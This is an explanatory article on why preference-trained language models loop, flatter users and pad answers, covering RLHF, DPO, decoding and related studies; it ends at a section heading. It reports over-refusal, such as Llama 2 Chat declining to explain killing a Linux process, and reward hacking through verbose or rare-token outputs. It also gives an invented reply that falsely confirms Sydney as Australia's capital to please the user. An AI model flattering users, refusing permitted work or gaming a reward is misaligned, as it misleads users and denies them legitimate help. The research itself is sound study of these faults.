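# How preference optimization makes language models repetitive, flattering and verbose

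## What is preference training, and which faults are in question?

Preference training is a stage in building a chat model. People, or other models acting as judges, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones marked better. The method became famous with ChatGPT in 2022 and is now routine. It made language models much easier to use, but it is also reputed to make them write long answers, flatter the user, reuse the same phrases or get stuck repeating themselves. Whether it does depends on how it changes a model's probabilities and on what counts as a fault.

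### Tokens, imitation and comparison

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes text in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives every possible next token a probability. To write an answer, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

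$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum of their logarithms. Preference training adjusts that sum, so it raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer without specifying how the probability of each token should change.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert prompts two models with the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

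Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does much of that work. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers, usually leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or another model has to write the good answers first. Comparing answers is easier than writing them. As Lambert points out, most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece.

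A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The dispreferred answer mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. The preferred answer is more accurate, but it is also longer and more formal, and nothing in the pair shows which of these properties made it preferred.

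### From comparisons to scores

To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects comparisons to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

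The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Conversely, a 60 to 40 split among raters implies a lead of about 0.41 points. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the win rates.

Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says it rests on two assumptions that practice violates: only score differences matter, and preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C). The second can fail when one rater cares most about accuracy, another about brevity and a third about warmth. Their majority votes may favor A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

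A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number after the last token of an answer. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points. The reward model can widen that lead by responding to anything that separates winners from losers. If the winners tend to be both better and longer, some of the credit may go to length, and the result is a length bias: a preference for longer answers beyond what their content earns.

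The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score. This takes N times the computation, but it makes it easy to see which traits the scores favor. The language model's weights do not change, so if a trait is more common among the answers kept than among all the answers drawn, the difference must come from the scores.

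### The objective, and what solves it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally one called PPO, shifts the model towards answers that score well. Left unchecked, this would drag the model far from the text on which the reward model's scores mean anything, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

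$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty besides the reward model's limited reach. It preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. A model that ends every conversation with the same sentence has partly collapsed in this way.

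The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to find. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, that of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now move the reward inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The reweighted probabilities no longer add up to one, so divide them by their sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, and subtract $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the reweighted distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. Hence

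$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model under this objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A slight bias in the scores can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for flattery. The formula assumes a model that can adopt any distribution, so a real network only approaches it after a finite amount of training.

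### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse. Solve it for the reward and the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Put the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, insert the difference into the reward model's loss, and the loss no longer mentions a reward model:

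$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the implicit reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

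At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the implied win rate rises only from 50% to 53% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Reaching 90% requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. This growth accumulates over all the tokens of both answers, so modest changes per token can be enough.

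Training raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the other, and gives a pair more weight when the implicit rewards rank it wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both probabilities can therefore fall, as long as that of the dispreferred answer falls further. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

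DPO spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries of Reddit posts by a DPO-trained model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Lambert, who used DPO to build several open models, estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance of full RLHF. He also says it was the dominant method for open models in 2024. Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in 2026, training on long agentic tasks, so a habit in a current model may have more than one source.

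### An answer with everything wrong

Suppose someone writing a pub quiz tells a chat model that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. An invented reply can display all the faults at once:

> Great question, and what a wonderful idea for a quiz! You're absolutely right: Sydney is the capital of Australia. As the capital, Sydney plays a vital role in the life of the nation. It is worth remembering that Sydney plays a vital role in the life of the nation. Let me know if you'd like any more quiz questions!

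The reply is repetitive, flattering and verbose, when "No, it's Canberra" would have been enough. But each of those words covers at least two different things, and the faults can easily occur separately. "Great question! It's Canberra" has the stock opening but gives the right answer. "Yes, Sydney" is more harmful because it is wrong, even though it is short.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, give the most careful current classification of these habits. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and divide what users complain about into seven categories. Each category has a question that an annotator must answer from the context.

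| Category | What appears in the text | What the annotator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Frequent "delve" or "intricate" | Is the word more common than in comparable writing, and does it do a job? |
| Stock framing | The same openings, summaries and invitations to continue | Does the frame help here, or does it turn up whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance, fixed paragraph rhythm | Does the structure advance the argument? |
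| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question, plan or story | Is the praise proportionate, and did the model assess the claim? |
| Canned empathy | Identical reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particulars? |
| Local repetition | Repeated clauses, passages or explanations | Does the repetition teach or sum up, or does it block progress? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | How much information does the reader get for the effort? |

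The scheme is a tool for coding answers, and Wu and colleagues ran no new tests. Of the 64 entries in their bibliography, 13 are research papers and 28 are public discussions or personal reviews. The discussions and reviews can suggest which faults to look for but cannot show how common those faults are.

### Repetition within an answer and across answers

The doubled sentence about Sydney's vital role is an example of local repetition. In its extreme form, the repetition loop, the model repeats the same words or passage, often until it hits the length limit. A loop can be detected in a single answer. "Great question" is a stock phrase, a wording that recurs across answers whether or not the conversation calls for it. Because the phrase might be apt in any one answer, detecting this fault takes many answers to comparable prompts, or one long conversation.

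Wu and colleagues propose two measures. Incidence is the share of answers in which a pattern occurs. Unwarranted incidence is the share in which it occurs and an annotator judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. If 60 answers in 100 end by offering more help, and the offer makes sense in 15 of them, incidence is 60% and unwarranted incidence is 45%. A word counter can measure incidence, but measuring unwarranted incidence requires people, or a judge that people have checked, along with a report of how often the annotators agreed.

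Repeating sentences is also a different fault from repeating actions. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been making the same tool call, with identical arguments, several times within one response, and replaced the model behind its service. The two faults may share some causes, but Xiaomi measured tool calls, and its report contains no evidence about prose.

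### Politeness and false agreement

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's work do not warrant. In the quiz reply, the serious instance is the confirmation that Sydney is the capital, and the compliment on the quiz is at worst a minor one. Wu and colleagues look for sycophancy in unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral validation, and reversals under pressure without new evidence. Identifying any of these requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation justified. Counting phrases does not measure sycophancy because it would flag "Great question! It's Canberra", which is correct, and miss "Yes, Sydney", which confirms an error.

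A model is right to change its answer after a user objects if the first answer was wrong. SycEval, a test that Wu and colleagues discuss, therefore separates changes that correct an answer from changes that make it wrong.

Developers sometimes combine several kinds of sycophancy in a single score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. It reports an average score of 1.60 for the model and 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, over roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each. The drop could reflect fewer compliments, fewer apologies or fewer endorsed falsehoods, which would matter to users to very different degrees.

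### Useful length and padding

Some questions need long answers, so measuring verbosity requires deciding how much text would have been enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, limit their test to 304 prompts for which a short answer is plainly best: 60 empty or unclear messages, 126 questions with a single factual answer, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. A model's score is the number of characters beyond that baseline, or zero if its reply is shorter.

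Against a baseline of "Canberra", the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 excess characters, and putting "Great question!" in front adds another 16. By design, the measure ignores whether an answer is correct, so "Sydney" scores zero. Borisov and colleagues found that the median excess varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models. The models also failed in different ways on different prompts, writing at length after an unclear message and surrounding one-line commands with explanation and formatting. The large spread suggests that chat models can avoid padding, though the comparison cannot show which stage of training produced it.

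It is harder to write down a minimal answer to an open question. An appendix to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows two answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from Tülu 3 70B after SFT and one from the same family after DPO. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second gives similar information but adds numbered lists, bold labels, and headed sections on applications and challenges. It is clearly longer, even though its developers used a version of DPO that controls for length. Lambert calls this mixture of length, lists, emojis and heavy formatting "chattiness", and defends some of it because structure can make an answer easier to use. A student new to the subject might agree, but someone who wanted a definition would consider most of the second answer padding.

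Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In one comparison, DPO's summaries won 47% of the time with that prompt, 54% when GPT-4 was also asked which summary was more concise, and 58% with human judges.

### Early signs of too much optimization

All these habits have long been suspected side effects of training. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists the signs of over-optimization in early chat models: stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!", uninformative answers full of repetition and hedging, pandering in the form of self-doubt, excessive apology and sycophancy, and refusals of harmless requests. One example output is the word "Javascript" repeated over and over. The refusals were notorious in 2023, when Llama 2 Chat declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, but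 complaints about them faded quickly.

An over-optimized model earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert's chapter on over-optimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples: verbose, confident answers that score well without helping more, and strings of rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model. The problem can arise when the reward model fails to fit people's preferences, when it overfits its training pairs, or when the language model optimizes too hard against it. Lambert considers it an open question which of these errors produces which symptom.

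## Why do language models repeat themselves before any preference training?

Repetition loops are older than preference-trained chat models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied them in GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI had trained only to predict web text. They had the model continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens and varied only the decoding method, the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and extends the most probable ones. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

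| Decoding method | Continuations ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% | 12.4 |

A loop is a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs three or more times in a row at the end of the generated text. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability of a token under the model, which is about 8% for human text and about 67% for greedy text. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which sharpens the distribution when T is below 1.

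The weights were the same throughout, so the decoding method alone determined whether most continuations looped or almost none did. Pure sampling, however, sometimes draws one of the tens of thousands of improbable tokens, and the text turns incoherent. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Its output came closest to human text.

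### The most probable text is not typical text

A good model's most probable output can be bad because the most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Human text similarly mixes predictable words with less probable, more informative ones. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this mix is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that the most probable output would still be bad in larger models trained the same way.

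The coin example shows why the most probable text is dull, but it doesn't explain loops. In Wikitext-103, a standard dataset of Wikipedia articles, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. A perfect model of such text would hardly ever start a loop, even under greedy decoding. So something must make real models assign repetition a higher probability than it has in human writing.

### How a loop sustains itself

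Language models repeat themselves partly because repetition makes further repetition more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and tracked how the probability of each token changed. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than the first time, even in the random strings. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off.

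The probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and higher than that of random strings as each was repeated. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, which are the most prone to this self-reinforcement.

The length of a loop depends steeply on the probability of staying in it. Suppose that a phrase has just ended and will occur again with probability $Q$ each time. The expected number of further copies is

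$$Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + \dots = \frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

With $Q$ at 0.8, about 4 more copies follow on average. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the chance of repeating to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 0.94, and the average to about 16 copies. If the 0.2 chance of not repeating is split among 20 tokens at 0.01 each, squaring leaves them a combined weight of only 0.002 against 0.64, and the average rises to 320 copies.

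Sharpening favors whichever continuation is already most likely, so it can also make loops less likely. A loop with a 40% chance against a single alternative would fall to 31%.

Preference training could sharpen a model in a similar way. If an answer's reward happened to equal $c$ times its log probability under the reference model, the optimal model under the RLHF objective would give that answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+c/\beta}$. When $c$ equals $\beta$, this is the square of the reference probability, but for whole answers rather than single tokens. Whether real preference training makes loops more common has to be tested experimentally.

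Nucleus sampling can turn a long loop into an endless one. With p at 0.9, a loop still has an exit if the repeating token has probability 0.8, because other tokens can be sampled. If the repeating token has probability 0.94, it is the only one in the nucleus, so the loop must continue. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this a lock. They tested for locks by repeating sentences and structured passages up to 200 times in the context of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no exit during the last ten copies, while pure sampling always left one.

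### Is the training objective to blame?

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why training produces it. One possible cause is the pretraining objective, which maximizes the likelihood of human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, find two flaws in this objective. It optimizes the whole distribution over next tokens, but greedy decoding uses only the most likely token. It also trains the model to continue human text, but in use the model continues its own output, and errors accumulate.

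Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *MIXCE* that the objective penalizes bad text only weakly. If a model gives 1% of its probability to text that no person would write, taking it proportionally from all other text, its loss on human text rises by only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. Greedy decoding can still produce the bad text.

In Welleck and colleagues' model, trained on Wikitext-103, 44.2% of the 4-grams (runs of four tokens) in greedy continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Accumulated errors cannot be the whole cause, because the model favored recent tokens even when the preceding text was human-written. Its top prediction was one of the previous 128 tokens in 62% of cases, while the true next token was among them in only 49%.

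Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a loss of $-\log(1-p(c))$ for every token $c$ that should become less probable, such as one that completes a repeated sequence. Applied to both human text and the model's own continuations, it cut duplicate 4-grams to 5.8%, while perplexity on human text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Two models can predict human text almost equally well and still differ greatly in how often they loop, so training for likelihood doesn't rule out loops. This doesn't show that the likelihood objective causes them, because a penalty aimed at repetition should reduce it whatever its cause.

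### Words that many others lead to

Another explanation looks to the structure of language. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, start from a simplified model in which the next word depends only on the current one. Under greedy decoding, every word in such a model has exactly one successor. The vocabulary is finite, so unless the text ends, it must return to a word it has already used and then cycle forever. With sampling, the risk of a cycle depends on how easily the text can return to a word. Fu and colleagues call the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to a word its inflow:

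$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i P(j \mid i)$$

Merging pairs of tokens with a high transition probability, so that "involved in" became one token, reduced repetition in a language model trained on Wikipedia. The share of text in repeated snippets fell from 36.8% with nucleus sampling to 28.6% with merging. Human ratings of repetition barely changed, rising from 3.38 to 3.40, where higher is better.

The theory extends to real models only if their probabilities at each step stay close to those of the simplified model. Self-reinforcement can make them differ greatly, because each earlier copy of the sentence changes the probability of "oranges" after "love".

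### Repetition in the training data

The most ambitious explanation is that all of this comes from the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted each of five datasets by how often pairs of words repeated, divided it into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

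Sorted parts of a dataset may differ in topic and style too, so Li and colleagues also changed how a model trained on a complete dataset. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly blocks attention to repeated runs of words during training so the model can't rely on them to predict what follows. They compared it with the earlier remedies on Wikitext-103 and tested whether those remedies worked specifically by penalizing repeated words.

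| Change in training | Share of words affected | Duplicate 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32.6% |
| Block attention to repeated runs | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Merge only those that repeat | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| Merge an equal number at random | 8.1% | 37.6% |
| Penalize all earlier words | 100% | 4.4% |
| Penalize only earlier words that repeat | 19.0% | 6.9% |
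| Penalize an equal number at random | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Penalize artificially repeated sentences | 25.0% | 28.3% |

The comparison is strong evidence against inflow as an independent cause. Merging only the pairs that repeat works as well as merging all of them, and merging random pairs doesn't help. The evidence against the likelihood objective is less clear. Penalizing random earlier words still removed two thirds of the duplicates, so that method gets much of its benefit without targeting the repeated words. But repetition dropout keeps the likelihood objective and nearly eliminates duplicates, so the objective alone can't be enough to produce them.

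Blocking attention to random tokens instead of repeated ones left 22.7% duplicates, which shows the choice of tokens matters. But blocking attention changes what the network can learn to copy and leaves the text unchanged, so the result supports an explanation based on copying at least as much as one based on data.

Copying also helps models predict human text. Repetition dropout raised perplexity on human text from 22.0 to 28.3, probably because an article has to keep using words tied to its subject, such as "crater" in an article about a crater. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of such words, the probability of the next mention dropped noticeably.

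Scale and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only partly reduce repetition. Repetition fell as models in the OPT family grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but greedy output from the 66-billion version was still highly repetitive. In text from Llama 2 7B, 38.5% of 4-grams were duplicates before SFT, compared with 8.9% after SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. After SFT on instruction data built from Wikipedia articles, 36.8% were still duplicates. SFT can therefore reduce repetition before any preference training, but the effect depends on the examples.

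### Same data, different models

If training data fully explained repetition, models trained on the same text should repeat themselves to a similar degree. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compares 17 independently trained models with a simple test. The test starts from two random tokens and keeps adding the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. It counts how many of 96 starting pairs end with one token repeating forever.

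Several of the models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, yet Pythia-410m ended on a self-repeating token in 45.8% of starts and Mamba-370m in 1.0%. The type of network doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m are both transformers and their rates were 43.2% and 5.2%. In a comparison across sizes, a line break was the token that six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models reached most often. The Pythia models then produced line breaks indefinitely, while the GPT-Neo models usually moved on to other text. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determine which token a model reaches and something in the weights determines whether it keeps repeating that token.

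The comparison also tested inflow. In 12 of 13 models, the most common destination was a token with very high inflow, but its inflow exceeded that of equally frequent tokens in only one. These destinations are common words, and their inflow adds nothing to the explanation beyond their frequency.

But the test cannot overturn Li and colleagues' result, because Vera Zúñiga did not change any model's training data. The models also differed in their tokenizers, optimizers and training schedules, any of which might account for the gap. A two-token window is also far from normal use, and in a companion test with a 16-token window, the self-repeating endings disappeared in four of six models. The results fit an account in which a network learns to copy from repetition in its training data, details of training determine how strongly copying reinforces itself, and decoding determines whether the text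 stops repeating. This account is an inference, and no single experiment has tested all of it.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops became rarer as chat models improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature.

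OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained to imitate the output of a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while the teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the excess must come from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues show how such errors can produce loops. Suppose that the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and goes back to restate something with probability $p$. The correct step is one of $n$ possibilities that the student cannot tell apart. To maximize likelihood, the student must match the average frequencies:

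$$P(\text{go back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each forward step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Suppose $p$, the teacher's chance of going back, is 0.3 and there are five possible forward steps. The teacher moves forward 70% of the time, but the student spreads that 70% evenly over the five steps, giving each one 14%. Going back is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Small transformers trained on a graph puzzle with these proportions looped at low temperature. Consistent with this, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard contest problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones.

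A model can also loop when it repeats a mistake. In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction and restarted its analysis, then made the same error and reached the same contradiction several times.

Raising the temperature largely removes the loops, but the student's responses stay longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard a higher temperature as a stopgap that doesn't correct the errors in learning.

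### Looking for loops inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that sustain a loop. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models split internal activations into a large set of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They found features related to repetition and strengthened them to produce examples of looping for training, because such examples are otherwise rare. This shows that the features can cause repetition, not just that they correlate with it.

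Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models. These are finished chat models, so the results concern how loops work, not which stage of training created them. The models failed at long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

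Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed the loops in the smallest model on the prompts used to find that neuron. The other three models required changes to three neurons, 1,062 neurons and three expert modules, respectively. On held-out prompts and random seeds, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses across the four models.

The single neuron in the paper's title is not a general switch for repetition. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six other looping responses per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched their original choice. Random edits of the same size worked about as well in one model, and in the smallest model when it wrote a chain of thought. With longer responses, the two larger models often kept correcting themselves about facts they could not recall, because removing a loop does not supply the missing fact.

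### What it costs to penalize repetition

Most users of open models can't retrain them, so they reduce repetition by changing the decoding. The common penalties act on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, and a repetition penalty rescales the logit. All three also penalize tokens that need to recur, such as line breaks and variable names. N-gram blocking is stricter and forbids any repeated sequence of tokens of a given length.

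Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, evaluated a more selective method called DRY. It penalizes a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. They counted how often a new token extended a copied run of at least four tokens. Averaged over three models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rate was 12.4% with no intervention, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY.

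Blocking achieved 4.3%, but it lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by more than ten percentage points. DRY caused no measurable drop there.

Chen and Wang, who tested smaller models, did find that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. They also found loops that it cannot stop. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so the penalty never grows large in structured output such as JSON. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in one of their experiments had at most seven tokens between such marks.

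Their alternative to DRY's length rule counts how many times the same continuation has already occurred, however short the lines. With this change, 1 of 1,800 structured responses ran to the length limit, compared with 150 under DRY, and accuracy stayed the same as with ordinary sampling. However, it produced fewer new items in itemized lists.

A strong penalty can even cause the fault it is meant to prevent. Lazaridis and colleagues set the repetition penalty to 1.30 in a Gemma model and asked for a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the length limit and its syntax became invalid. The penalty had made the correct command `writeln!` less probable after its first use, and the model produced `writable!`, which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

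## How does a slight bias in ratings become a strong habit?

Preference training can make a model end almost every answer with an offer such as "Let me know if you'd like more examples", even if raters like such offers only slightly. A penalty on repeated tokens doesn't stop this, because the offer occurs once per answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain how a slight preference can have this effect. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but most of their mathematics applies to any trait of an answer.

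### From 55% of comparisons to 96% of answers

Suppose that raters compare answers that are equally good except that one ends with an offer of more help, and that they choose the one with the offer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the offer is then worth

$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

points of reward. Suppose also that 30% of the reference model's answers contain an offer and that nothing else distinguishes them from the rest. The ideal model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The odds of an offer, initially 30 to 70, therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

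| KL coefficient β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

The raters were almost evenly split, but at a β of 0.05 the model makes the offer nearly every time. An answer with an offer scores 0.2 points higher than the same answer without one, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from making the offer every time.

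The objective doesn't make the model's share match the raters' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the two agree at a β of 1 only if the reference model already gives both kinds of answer equal probability. In this example, the model's share is below the raters' 55% at a β of 1, above it at 0.1, and happens to match it at about 0.19. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure doesn't remove this dependence on the reference model.

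*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that with a small β, even a perfect training algorithm would produce a model with little variety.

### When a trait grows

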